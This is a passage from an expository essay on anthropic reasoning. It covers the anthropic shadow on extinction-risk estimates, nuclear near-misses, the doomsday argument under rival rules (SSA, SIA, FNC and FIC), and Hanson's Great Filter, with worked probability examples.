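Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that none of these corrections is needed. A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had also concluded that the plain estimate from the record is probably acceptable. Thomas's argument uses a model he calls Supervolcano, in which there is one Earthling in each generation until life ends. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with unknown probability P, and life survives each eruption with known probability Q. Jack, the nth Earthling for some large n, finds that eruptions preceded a fraction f of the generations so far and that none ended life. The question is whether he should conclude that P is close to f.

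Thomas starts with an example in which Jacob tosses a coin of unknown bias many times, gets heads in a fraction f of the tosses, and concludes that the chance of heads is close to f. Each time Jacob's dog sees heads, it barks with a known probability, but it stays silent throughout. The silence gives Jacob no further information about the coin, because he has already counted the heads. If he hadn't counted them, the silence would be evidence that there were few.

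Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction, and studies the Earth's record. For her, an eruption corresponds to heads and a fatal eruption to a bark, so she too should conclude that P is close to f. Jack has the same records, and both know that an nth Earthling exists. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Given what they both know, being Jack and being Jill are equally likely whatever the value of P, so Jack should give the same estimate as Jill. Thomas holds that it does not matter that Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption and Jack could not, because beliefs should depend on the evidence people actually have.

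He explains the factor of 5.5 with three claims.

- **A:** Life's long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare.
- **B:** *Given* that survival, the frequency of past events is evidence for a true rate higher than the observed one.
- **C:** The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a reliable estimate.

An example with eleven generations and one survived eruption shows the cancellation. Let Q be 0.1, and compare the hypothesis that P is 1/11, the observed frequency, with the hypothesis that P is 1/2, the "corrected" figure.

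| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/11 | Probability if P = 1/2 | Which value it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven generations (A) | 0.391 | 0.0014 | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival (B) | 0.099 | 0.386 | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both (C) | 0.0386 | 0.00054 | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

One head in eleven tosses of a coin also favours a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by 72 to 1. The 5.5 comes from reasoning about B alone. Planets where P is 1/2 typically show a frequency of 1/11 if their people survive, but people rarely survive on such planets, so a planet with that record probably isn't one where P is 1/2. Thomas calls reasoning about B alone a form of base-rate neglect, as when a doctor interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

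This also changes what we can infer from Eddington's fishing net. Normally, we can't learn anything about small fish by using a net with six-inch holes. But if somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes would be evidence that the pond had no small fish. On Thomas's view, humanity's age is similarly evidence of a low extinction rate, because a high rate would have made that age unlikely.

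He finds the same fault in the test by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who treat the fact that humans became observers as background and ignore what it implies about the rate. The full evidence is that humans both survived for 200,000 years and became observers within that time. Its likelihood is e^(−200,000m) times the chance of becoming observers in 200,000 years of survival. The second factor is the same for every m, so the original bounds do not change. For vacuum decay, he uses the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang in the same way and finds that τ is at least 4.5 billion years, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion.

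### What the reply assumes about observers

The step from Jacob to Jill needs more justification than it seems to, because a fatal eruption changes how many people ever live and a bark does not. Thomas assumes that people who know who they are should match their beliefs to the known chances. If they should instead do this *before* learning who they are, as SSA suggests, then learning their identity shifts probability towards hypotheses with fewer people, and Jill's estimate no longer matches Jacob's. SIA removes this shift. Thomas defends his assumption by arguing that nobody works out how a coin toss will affect the future population before trusting that the chance of heads is one half.

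We can test how much depends on this with another invented example. The world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each generation has one person, and the chance that life ends after any generation is 80 per cent in a dangerous world and 20 per cent in a safe one. You find yourself in the second generation.

| Rule and setting | Probability that your world is dangerous |
|---|---|
| SIA, any number of planets | 20% |
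| SSA, one planet, at most two generations | 20% |
| SSA, one planet, at most three generations | 24% |
| SSA, many planets that all share one rate, everyone in the reference class | 27% |
| SSA, many planets that all share one rate, only second-generation people in the class | 50% |
| SSA, many planets, half dangerous and half safe, only second-generation people in the class | 20% |

The probability began at 50 per cent, so survival is evidence of safety in every row but one. The small rise to 24 per cent comes from the third generation, which is less likely to exist in a dangerous world. This is a doomsday argument, which the next section discusses, and is unrelated to catastrophes missing from the historical record.

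In the row where the probability stays at 50 per cent, claim B holds without claim A, and a correction like that of Ćirković and colleagues would be right. That result requires SSA, a reference class restricted to people at our stage, and many planets that share the unknown rate. If there are enough planets, somebody is certain to reach the second generation whether the rate is high or low, so their existence is no evidence about the rate. The unknown rate of supervolcanoes depends at least partly on a planet's own geology, so the last row is a better guide to them. Vacuum decay would have the same rate everywhere, so it is the best candidate for a real anthropic shadow. Even for vacuum decay, the disputed figures are 2.5 and 4.5 billion years.

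*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that nobody could observe a lifeless world, but denies that this explains why a world with life exists. It agrees with Thomas that existence can count as evidence, but acknowledges that its own argument depends on this point. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that corrections for selection apply to any set of things subject to uncertain selection and have no special connection with observers, which fits Thomas's comparison with a coin. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* treats the choice of reference class as the central difficulty, and in the table that choice moves the answer from 27 to 50 per cent.

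### Nuclear near-misses

The Cold War raises the same question over a much shorter period. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* lists several occasions when nuclear war came close, including the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. In 1979 somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into the American early-warning computer, and in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov broke protocol during a false alarm. In 1995 an alert over a Norwegian research rocket reached Boris Yeltsin.

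Our survival is evidence that the Cold War was less dangerous. *Anthropics made easy?* reports that Armstrong asked seven people at or around a conference whether this was so, and five got it wrong. Survival is informative even though anyone discussing the Cold War must have survived it, because the question is how probable a safe Cold War is, given survival. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe Cold War and a dangerous one were equally likely, with survival chances of 95 and 60 per cent. Bayes' rule gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), so survival raises the probability that it was safe from 50 to 61 per cent. This modest increase doesn't show that the period was safe.

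Armstrong has since marked the rest of his post as obsolete. That part proposes a general rule for anthropic probabilities, which this step doesn't depend on. Commenters disputed how to formalise the question, because people living after the Cold War already know they survived and can't learn it again. That is a reason not to count survival twice, but a 50 per cent prior that ignores survival still has to be updated on it once.

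Sandberg calculates an average risk of nuclear war of 1.4 per cent a year (90 per cent range 0.07 to 4.1 per cent) from 70 years without one, treating every yearly probability as equally likely beforehand. He suspects such estimates are too low. In his model, the world moves at random between levels of international tension, and the most dangerous level can lead to a war that leaves no observers. Histories that end in survival contain more moves towards peace than we should expect from the true probabilities, especially in the distant past. Thomas's reply applies here too. Although survivors of a dangerous world see a misleadingly peaceful history, such a world is less likely to have survivors.

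The anthropic correction would be tiny in any case if most nuclear wars left survivors. If one in a thousand caused extinction, Q would be 0.999, and the true probability of war could exceed the apparent one by only about 0.1 per cent under the formula of Ćirković and colleagues. Sandberg replies that the bias remains if a war leaves far fewer observers. His argument depends on the choice of anthropic rule, because it relies on counting people instead of worlds.

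A more serious difficulty is that Thomas's Jack knows the chance of surviving each eruption, while we don't know how likely each near-miss was to become a war. If the four cases above were equally dangerous and independent, and we initially treat every probability of escalation as equally likely, the average chance that a near-miss leads to war is 1 in 6, with a 90 per cent range from 1 to 45 per cent. Four near-misses in 70 years would then imply a risk of about 1 per cent a year. Finding eight more would raise the estimate only to about 1.2 per cent, because twelve near-misses without a war would suggest that each was less dangerous. Details of how each one ended would be more useful than a longer list. A near-miss that ended without war only because one officer distrusted his instruments should get a higher probability of escalation than a false alarm that several people caught independently.

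### Risks with a short record

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bounds apply only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined. Modern conditions can make a natural hazard worse, as when air travel spreads a disease, but we can still use the bounds to calculate how much the risk must have grown to reach a given level. For example, anyone who thinks a natural disease has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk at least 14 times.

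The long record of human survival is almost irrelevant to weapons that our ancestors never faced. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the lower figure would mean a 1-in-3,000 chance of extinction in 1962, more than four times the most cautious bound on natural risk. *Extinction of the human species* predicts that further technical advances will make still more devastating weapons possible, and there is no record of survival yet for those.

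A short record can rule out little, as the formula from the start of this section shows. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years. With the one-in-ten cut-off, mT is again 2.3, so the upper bound on m is 0.029, or nearly 3 per cent a year. A hazard that high would make extinction within a century 94 per cent likely. For a technology only ten years old, the same calculation gives a bound of about 21 per cent a year. Any useful estimate therefore has to come from models of how the technology could cause extinction and from expert judgement.

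## What our place in human history implies

Our survival so far tells us very little about the risks from new technologies, because their record is so short. Supporters of the doomsday argument think our position among all the people who will ever live is also evidence about our future. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far, which puts us among the very first people if humanity fills the galaxy and lasts for millions of years, but in an ordinary position if it dies out within a few centuries. They take this as evidence for the shorter future.

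Carter presented the argument in lectures and Leslie developed it in print. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, report that the physicist Holger Nielsen and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott found versions of it independently.

### Gott's interval

Let F be the fraction of all human births that have already happened. Gott assumes that nothing makes our position special, so F is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. There is then a 95 per cent chance that F is between 0.025 and 0.975. If there have been P births so far, the total is P/F, and the number still to come is P(1 − F)/F. The two limits give:

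- if F = 0.975, future births = P × 0.025/0.975 = P/39
- if F = 0.025, future births = P × 0.975/0.025 = 39P

*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) uses an estimate of 109 billion births so far, which puts future births between 2.8 billion and 4.3 trillion. *Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson 2016) gives the current rate as 140 million births a year. At that rate, humanity would last between 20 years and 30,000 years more.

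Lacki's "Noonday Argument" parodies this reasoning. It would also be surprising to find ourselves almost exactly in the middle of history, since the chance that F lies within 0.025 of one half is only 5 per cent. We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the number of future births is outside the range of roughly 100 to 120 billion, which allows for an endless future. Both intervals follow from the same assumption, so the argument doesn't depend on the oddity of living near the beginning of history. Our position counts against a long history because any particular position, early or late, is less probable in a long history than in a short one.

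Gott later explained that he was using a vague prior, in which the probability of a total of N births falls as 1/N. The chance of having any particular birth rank P among N people is also 1/N, so by Bayes' rule the posterior falls as 1/N², and the chance that the total exceeds x is P/x. Cutting off 2.5 per cent at each end puts the total between P/0.975 and 40P, the same interval as before. Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, cuts off only the upper end and gets a 95 per cent chance that the total is at most 20 times your birth rank.

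That limit depends heavily on the prior. If the prior fell as 1/√N, the limit would be 400 times your birth rank. Benétreau-Dupin finds it suspicious that ignorance should produce any prediction, and proposes representing ignorance with a family of priors. But someone estimating humanity's chances of survival does know something about asteroids, volcanoes and weapons, and Gott's version of the argument can't take that knowledge into account.

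### The Carter–Leslie version

Carter and Leslie start from the estimator's own probabilities and adjust them. Suppose, for illustration, that only two futures are possible: a short one with 200 billion births in total and a long one with 200 trillion. After considering all the dangers she knows of, the estimator gives the short future a probability of 5 per cent. She then takes account of being roughly the 100-billionth human. Under SSA, with everyone who ever lives in the reference class, the chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion in the short future and 1 in 200 trillion in the long one. Bayes' rule gives:

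P(short | birth rank) = (0.05 / 200 billion) / (0.05 / 200 billion + 0.95 / 200 trillion) = 50 / 50.95 ≈ 0.98

The argument multiplies the prior odds, here by 1,000, but doesn't supply them. If her prior for the short future had been one in a million, it would have risen only to about one in a thousand. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, uses this point against Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, who objected that the same reasoning, applied to the minutes of your life, implies that you will die before you finish reading their article. Your prior for dying in the next half hour is so small that it stays small even when the odds are multiplied by a large factor.

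The factor is large in this example because the two futures differ so much in size. Korb and Oliver considered someone who is the 60-billionth human and thinks every total up to 2,048 billion equally likely. Taking birth rank into account lowers this person's expected total from about 1,050 billion to 562 billion. (Bostrom gives 994 billion for the first figure, which is the expected number of *future* births.) Kopf and colleagues also find that the effect depends on the prior, using priors that follow a power of N, the total number of humans. Birth rank makes a big difference only for priors between two extremes. If the prior falls faster than 1/N², an early end was already likely before considering birth rank, and if it rises with N, the expected total remains very large afterwards.

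A Cro-Magnon who had reasoned this way would have been badly wrong, but Bostrom doesn't think this refutes the argument. If everyone in history guesses that they are not among the first tenth of humans, nine-tenths of them will be right.

### How SIA cancels the shift

Under SIA, your existence makes the more populous future more likely. As in God's Coin Toss, this cancels the shift your birth rank produces towards the less populous future.

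| | Weight of short future | Weight of long future | Probability of short future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% |
| After multiplying by total people (in billions) | 10 | 190,000 | 0.005% |
| After dividing by total people for birth rank | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% |

The two effects cancel for any numbers, because SIA multiplies the prior probability of each total N by N, and conditioning on your birth rank divides it by N. Your rank then only rules out totals smaller than itself. In his chapter, Bostrom credits Dennis Dieks with the first version of this objection, in 1992, and Kopf and colleagues with the first proof that the cancellation is exact.

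We can see why by imagining a hundred worlds, five with the short future and 95 with the long one. Each world contains one 100-billionth human. If all hundred of them bet on a short future, only five win. This count includes only people in our position, across all the histories that might have happened, whereas the count in the Cro-Magnon defence included everyone in a single history. A defender of SSA will object that there is only one world, and that imagining a hundred real ones changes the problem.

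Kopf and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the doomsday argument. They point out that the estimator's 5 per cent could be either the probability that human history is short or the probability that it is short *given that she is in it*. If she means the latter, she has already given extra weight to populous histories, and learning her birth rank should correct for this. They regard the plain probability of a short history as more basic. It is also what an estimator gets by adding up the risks from asteroids, war and disease, which favours the cancellation in practice. Leslie had considered the objection and rejected it, because it seemed to treat us as immaterial souls who had once hoped for a body and had better chances when there were more bodies. Dieks (2007) reaches the same cancellation without assuming SIA. He argues that our beliefs should change drastically if we forget the date,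 and that learning the year then reverses the change.

*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) gives an example that does not involve souls. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with one of them or with both. If with only one, he will choose the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't yet read. You are his child, and you know all this except the order of the cities. You were certain to be born if he was having two children, but had only a 1/2 chance if he was having one, so the probability that you are his only child is 1/3. You then learn that your city comes first. Given that, you would have been born in either case, so the probability becomes 1/2. Your mother, who existed whatever the coin showed, assigns the same probabilities as you at both stages.

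Someone who applies SSA with only the sailor's children in the reference class instead starts with a probability of 1/2 of being an only child. An only child is certain to be in the first city, while one of two children has a probability of 1/2 of being there. Learning that they are in the first city therefore raises the probability to 2/3, which differs from the mother's answer and is a small-scale version of the doomsday shift. But SSA gives the mother's answer if the reference class also includes everyone else in the world. For humanity, widening the class in this way requires including observers who aren't human.

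### Other civilisations

Suppose you know that there are a million civilisations with 200 billion people each and a million with 200 trillion each, but not which kind ours is. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom shows that SSA then leaves the prior unchanged. Most people belong to large civilisations, so being human makes it more likely that humanity is one of them, but your early birth rank exactly cancels this. If you don't know what proportion of civilisations are small, the cancellation is incomplete, because your rank is also evidence that small ones are common, and hence that ours is probably small.

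Simpson argues that SIA does not remove this remaining shift. He concludes that the risk of extinction is about 0.2 per cent a year, which implies a 13 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct this century. His calculation assumes that the total number of observers in the universe does not depend on how long civilisations last. For a given total, there must then be more civilisations if they are short-lived, and so more people with a rank like ours.

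Suppose instead that there are a million civilisations whether they are short-lived or long-lived. A million people then have our rank in either case, and SIA cancels the shift completely. This assumption seems more natural, since the number of civilisations presumably depends on planets and evolution, unless long-lived civilisations crowd out others. Neal likewise argues, more generally, that the probability that someone in your exact situation exists depends on how many species reach your birth rank, not on what happens to them afterwards.

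### The price of SIA

Bostrom illustrates SIA's bias towards populous theories with a thought experiment called the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists plan a simple experiment to decide between two equally well-supported theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers almost certain. We can't use birth rank to cancel this preference, because nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the universe.

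The experiment would hardly affect the philosopher's conclusion. Even if it favoured the less populous theory, and such results were wrong only one time in a million, the philosopher would still put the odds at a million to one for the more populous theory. The same reasoning would give a theory with infinitely many observers a probability of one, provided its prior was above zero.

Those who accept SIA have defended it with a real case. In 1983 the astronomer Marochnik proposed that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow zone, which might cover between 1 and 10 per cent of the galaxy, and he placed the Sun in that zone. Under SSA, the Sun's position makes his theory 10 to 100 times more probable relative to one in which such planets form everywhere. Under SIA, it only offsets the fact that his theory implies fewer observers. Neal reports that Olum sides with SIA here, while Leslie, Bostrom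 and Ćirković side against it.

To decide between them, Neal imagines beings made of plasma who live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. Suppose the zone contains a tenth of all stars. When the beings in our Sun discover that it has an inhabited planet, the discovery counts ten to one against Marochnik, because on his theory only a tenth of stars could have one. Learning that the Sun is in the special zone then counts ten to one in his favour. The two updates cancel, which agrees with SIA. Neal compares this to finding a certain fish in an acidic lake, which doesn't show whether the fish lives only in acidic lakes.

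Neal concludes that the philosopher may well be right when two theories disagree about how densely observers populate a universe of a given size. He thinks no clear conclusion is possible in the hardest case, where the theories disagree about the size of the universe, as in Bostrom's original story. The doomsday argument seems closer to the case about density, because a long and a short human future could take place in the same universe.

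Lacki rejects both assumptions. His objection to SIA is that it requires us to start out believing a galactic future to be 10^20 times more likely than extinction in 2100, then return to even odds on learning the date, and nobody reasons this way. But he considers the doomsday argument equally presumptuous in the opposite direction. Someone who applied SSA consistently would have to conclude that astronomers who reported a galaxy-spanning society were faking their data. Taken to its limit, SSA's penalty on theories with many observers favours the belief that you are the only observer. In Lacki's framework, an outsider who drew one human at random from all of history and found that her birth rank was low could validly infer a short history, but we cannot infer this from our own birth rank, because facts about our own position do not directly constrain physical theories.

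### Who counts as one of us

Anyone who applies SSA without SIA has to decide who belongs in the reference class. Suppose the long future contains 200 billion people like us, and the rest of its 200 trillion inhabitants are posthumans or minds in computers. The updated probability of the short future, which started at 5 per cent, then depends on how many of these posthumans and computer minds are in the reference class.

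| Members of the reference class in the long future | Factor in favour of the short future | Probability of the short future |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 trillion | 1,000 | 98% |
| 2 trillion | 10 | 34% |
| Only the 200 billion people like us | 1 | 5% |

Neal regards deciding who counts as "human" as an ethical judgement, and finds it absurd that this should affect a factual belief about whether our descendants will settle the galaxy. He reports Bostrom's reply that choosing a reference class is like choosing a prior, but rejects the comparison because a prior expresses beliefs about the world and a reference class does not. In another of his examples, archaeologists discover that an extra 100 billion people once lived in China, which raises our birth rank and roughly doubles the odds of settling the galaxy. He also asks why the argument should count people rather than intellectual communities.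 Civilisations that collapse split into many communities, while one that settles the galaxy probably stays in contact and remains a single community, so counting communities makes the argument favour the galactic future.

Simpson considers the variety of classes harmless, because each is used to estimate only its own size. In your city or your country, the number of people born south of you is a fair guide to the number born north of you. He warns only against choosing a class after the fact, such as everyone born since the invention of nuclear weapons. This is a good answer for someone who wants to know the size of a particular class. But if the class is people like us, it could end early through extinction or through gradual change into something else. The gradual change would still count as survival, so the end of the class would not necessarily mean the end of humanity.

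Bostrom (2000) modified SSA so that it still allows scientists to test theories but does not lead to the doomsday conclusion. Under SIA the problem disappears, as it did with the chimpanzees in Olum's example, provided the class includes everyone who could be in your situation.

### Conditioning on everything you know

Neal's own rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), replaces both SSA and SIA. Indexical information is information about which person, place or time is yours. Under FNC, you use everything you know, down to your most trivial memories, but only as evidence that *somebody* with those memories exists.

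Let ε be the tiny chance that a given person at our point in history has exactly your memories. These memories include evidence that about 100 billion people came before you, so only someone with roughly your birth rank could have them. To simplify, suppose that only one rank fits. That rank exists in both the short and the long future, so the chance that somebody has your memories is ε in each. The probability of the short future therefore stays at 5 per cent. It doesn't matter whether posthumans count, since none of them could have your memories.

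In the Presumptuous Philosopher case, however, more observers mean more chances for someone with your memories to exist, so FNC gives the same answer as SIA. FNC also works only if the universe is unlikely to contain duplicates of you. Neal estimates that there are about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of human memories, so duplicates are unlikely even in an enormous finite universe, but an infinite one would contain somebody with your memories whatever else was true. Simpson objects to FNC because he thinks your memories are like the numbers from an old lottery draw, picked out only after the event. If someone looks up a draw and tells you its six numbers, you learn nothing about how many draws there have been, even though any particular set of numbers is more likely to have come up if there were many.

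*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, by Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, adds a step that FNC leaves out. Their rule, full indexical conditioning (FIC), multiplies the chance that somebody with your memories exists by the chance of selecting that person at random from the reference class. With N people in the class, the result is ε × 1/N. This again makes the short future 1,000 times more probable relative to the long one, and its probability rises to 98 per cent. In the Presumptuous Philosopher case, the chance that a universe with M observers contains someone with your memories is about εM, and the chance of selecting that person is 1/M. The product is ε for both theories, so the physicists still need an experiment to decide between them.

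| Rule | Probability of short future | Odds on the more populous theory of the universe | Needs a reference class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 98% | 1 to 1 | Yes |
| SIA | 5% | A trillion to 1 | No |
| FNC | 5% | A trillion to 1, if duplicates are unlikely | No |
| FIC | 98% | 1 to 1 | Yes |

None of these four rules both leaves the estimator's 5 per cent alone and gives the physicists a reason to run their experiment.

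Brewer, Lewis and Goodman claim that any large enough class gives the same result, and they defend this by rewriting unknown populations as unknown proportions. Whether the claim holds depends on the estimator's other beliefs. Suppose she knows that there are a billion billion aliens and includes them in the class. Her chance of being any particular observer is then almost the same whether humanity has 200 billion members or 200 trillion, so the probability of a short future stays at 5 per cent. That probability shifts only if she thinks the *proportion* of observers who are human, rather than the number of aliens, is independent of how long humanity lasts.

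Neal also objects that the doomsday reasoning works in reverse. By the same logic, someone who knows that she will be the last human to die should begin to doubt that billions of people ever lived. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman accept the inference, but reply that her evidence about the size of past populations would be so strong that a factor of 1/N would hardly change her estimate, and that she could never be sure there were no other survivors. This is a fair defence of inferences about the past, but when we use the factor to forecast, we have no records of future populations to weigh against it.

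### Known chances

The doomsday shift looks especially odd when the prior is a known physical chance. Suppose astronomers calculate that an asteroid has a 5 per cent chance of ending human history after 200 billion births, and everyone agrees that there will be 200 trillion births if it misses. Someone who applies SSA with all humans in the reference class must be 98 per cent confident that it will hit, although the measurements haven't changed. According to the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, we should usually match our degrees of belief to the chances we know. Bostrom (2001) lists an apparent conflict with this principle among the bizarre consequences of SSA, along with apparent backward causation and psychic powers.

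In *Doomsday and objective chance*, Thomas (2021) develops a version of the principle for exceptional cases and argues that it defuses the doomsday argument. If he is right, the estimator should keep to the astronomers' 5 per cent. A defender of SSA can reply that the word "usually" allows exceptions. A reliable message from the future would override a known chance, and birth rank might be similar evidence. Moreover, few of an estimator's inputs are known chances. Her 5 per cent for human extinction is probably an average over rival theories of how dangerous technology is, and she needs a further assumption about how her existence bears on those theories.

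*Against Self-Location* (2024) questions whether such rules have any authority. If SSA is neither rationally compelling nor empirically testable, it is unclear why anyone should adopt it as a methodological rule. The criticism does not apply to everyday uses, such as treating yourself as a random driver to predict which motorway lane moves faster.

Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, examines a related argument based on importance instead of birth rank. If humanity has a long future, people alive at this apparently crucial moment may be among the most important who will ever live. That seems very unlikely in advance, so perhaps we should consider a short future more likely. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the original's crucial flaw, but that we need not accept its conclusion.

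### From total births to survival and singletons

Even if we accept the doomsday argument, it only changes the probabilities of hypotheses about the total number of births. At 140 million births a year, there will be about 24 billion more by 2200. The short future in the example has 100 billion more births, which would take about 700 years. Raising its probability from 5 to 98 per cent therefore has no effect on the chance of survival to 2200. Gott's prior does affect that chance, because it gives weight to much earlier endings. With 100 billion births so far, it implies a 24/124, or about 19 per cent, chance that history ends within the next 24 billion births.

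Birth rates could also change. Simpson notes that if people lived almost indefinitely and had few children, humanity could last a very long time without many more births. This way of avoiding the doomsday argument's conclusion fails if the reference class consists of moments of experience instead of people, because a longer life contains more moments.

The argument does not identify a cause of extinction either. Suppose the estimator's 5 per cent consists of 4 percentage points for engineered pandemics and 1 for nuclear war, and that either would end history after the same total number of people had lived. The shift multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so pandemics remain four times as likely as war.

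Birth rank can change the probability of a singleton only if singletons are linked to the total number of births. Suppose, again for illustration, that a singleton has a prior probability of 40 per cent, and that total births stay at 200 billion in 10 per cent of futures with a singleton and 40 per cent of those without. The factor of 1,000 then lowers the probability of a singleton from 40 to 14 per cent. If the 10 and 40 per cent are swapped, perhaps because a singleton would strictly limit population, the probability rises to 73 per cent. Under SIA or FNC, it stays at 40 per cent in both cases.

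## What the absence of visible aliens implies

The night sky offers evidence about civilisations elsewhere, whereas the doomsday argument compares us with other people in our own. The observable universe contains roughly 10^22 stars, many much older than the Sun, and astronomers have seen no sign that anyone has spread out from any of them. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) infers that some obstacle makes dead matter extremely unlikely to give rise to a civilisation that visibly spreads through space. He calls this obstacle the Great Filter and asks how much of it humanity has already passed.

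### A product of probabilities

Hanson's path from dead matter to a spreading civilisation has nine steps: a suitable star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple single-celled life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and expansion across space. The chance that a star system completes the path is the product of the probabilities of each step given the steps before it.

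An estimator only needs to divide the steps into two groups, those up to our stage and those after it. Let p be the chance that a star produces a civilisation at our stage, and q, the expansion probability, be the chance that such a civilisation later spreads across galaxies. Among N stars, the expected number of expanding civilisations is N × p × q. Since we see none, this number is unlikely to be much larger than one.

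Hanson uses a figure of 10^21 stars, so the chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours (p) times the chance that such a civilisation then expands (q) can't be much more than 10^-21. He gives our descendants a chance of more than one in a thousand of expanding within the next million years. If q is one in a thousand, p can be at most about 10^-18. The limit on q falls as p rises, so if one star in a million produces a civilisation like ours, q can be at most about 10^-15.

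All this assumes that an expanding civilisation would be easy to notice. Hanson argues that life on Earth has filled every niche it could reach, that a few willing colonists are enough to start an expansion, and that colonists would visibly alter the stars they used. There has also been plenty of time for colonists to spread. Bostrom (2008) calculates in *Where Are They?* that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. At a hundredth of the speed of light they might need twenty million years, still far less than the billions of years intelligent life takes to evolve.

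### Where the filter could be

Bostrom therefore hopes that space probes will find Mars sterile. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the main obstacle is the origin of life, a 40 per cent chance that it is a later biological step, and a 20 per cent chance that it lies ahead of us. If life had arisen independently on Mars, its origin could hardly be the main obstacle, and the chance that the obstacle lies ahead of us would rise to 33 per cent. Fossils of something like a vertebrate would also rule out most of the later biological steps, and Bostrom says they would be by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover.

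A filter that lies ahead has to stop almost every civilisation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that even 99 per cent of civilisations destroying themselves would do little to explain the empty sky. Bostrom rules out asteroids and supervolcanoes because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. He also rules out collapses followed by recovery, because a delay of a thousand years makes no difference on this timescale. He thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that virtually all advanced civilisations discover and that almost always leads to disaster. The disasters he lists include a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime, so a late filter could stop a civilisation without killing anyone.

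Bostrom looks for past obstacles among steps that happened only once, and long after their prerequisites were in place. Flight and sight evolved several times, so neither is a good candidate. Complex cells seem to have evolved only once, about 1.8 billion years after simple ones.

A long delay may show that a step was hard, but not whether its chance was one in ten or one in a trillion. In Hanson's example, you have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and their expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where you succeed, the last three locks take an average of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, although the fifth is normally a hundred times as hard as the third. The same selection effect applies to Earth's history, because observers exist only on planets that completed every step in time.

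Biologists also disagree about whether there were any hard steps. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, conjecture that the two hardest were the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. In both cases the code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two have to emerge together. This would be good news, because both steps are behind us. But they also describe a reassessment by Mills and colleagues, who propose that no step was intrinsically improbable and that humans appeared when they did because the Earth's environment became suitable in stages. If that is right, either suitable planets are extremely rare or much of the filter may lie ahead.

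### How much the silence shows by itself

This disagreement about biology is central to Sandberg and colleagues' argument. They examine the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets with life. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they were certain of it.

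Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show the effect of replacing uncertain factors with single estimates. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting all nine to the midpoint, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1 in 10^43. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because several factors are sometimes very small at once.

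The real uncertainty is far wider. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that estimates of how often life begins could reasonably span 200 orders of magnitude. When they use ranges for all seven factors, the average number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but there is a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in it and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking account of the silence raises the first chance to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on which observations are included. Nearly all of the adjustment is to the estimate of how often life begins. The estimated lifetime of civilisations hardly changes, and they conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

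To see why, suppose that p is equally likely to be 10^-1, 10^-2 and so on down to 10^-40, that there are 10^21 stars, and that we would see any expanding civilisation. The estimator gives a 90 per cent probability to q = 0.5 and 10 per cent to q = 0.005. If q is 0.5, seeing none rules out values of p above about 10^-21, which leaves 20 of the 40 values. If q is 0.005, it rules out values above about 10^-19, which leaves 22. This evidence therefore favours the lower value of q by only about 22 to 20, and the probability that q is 0.005 rises from 10 to 11 per cent.

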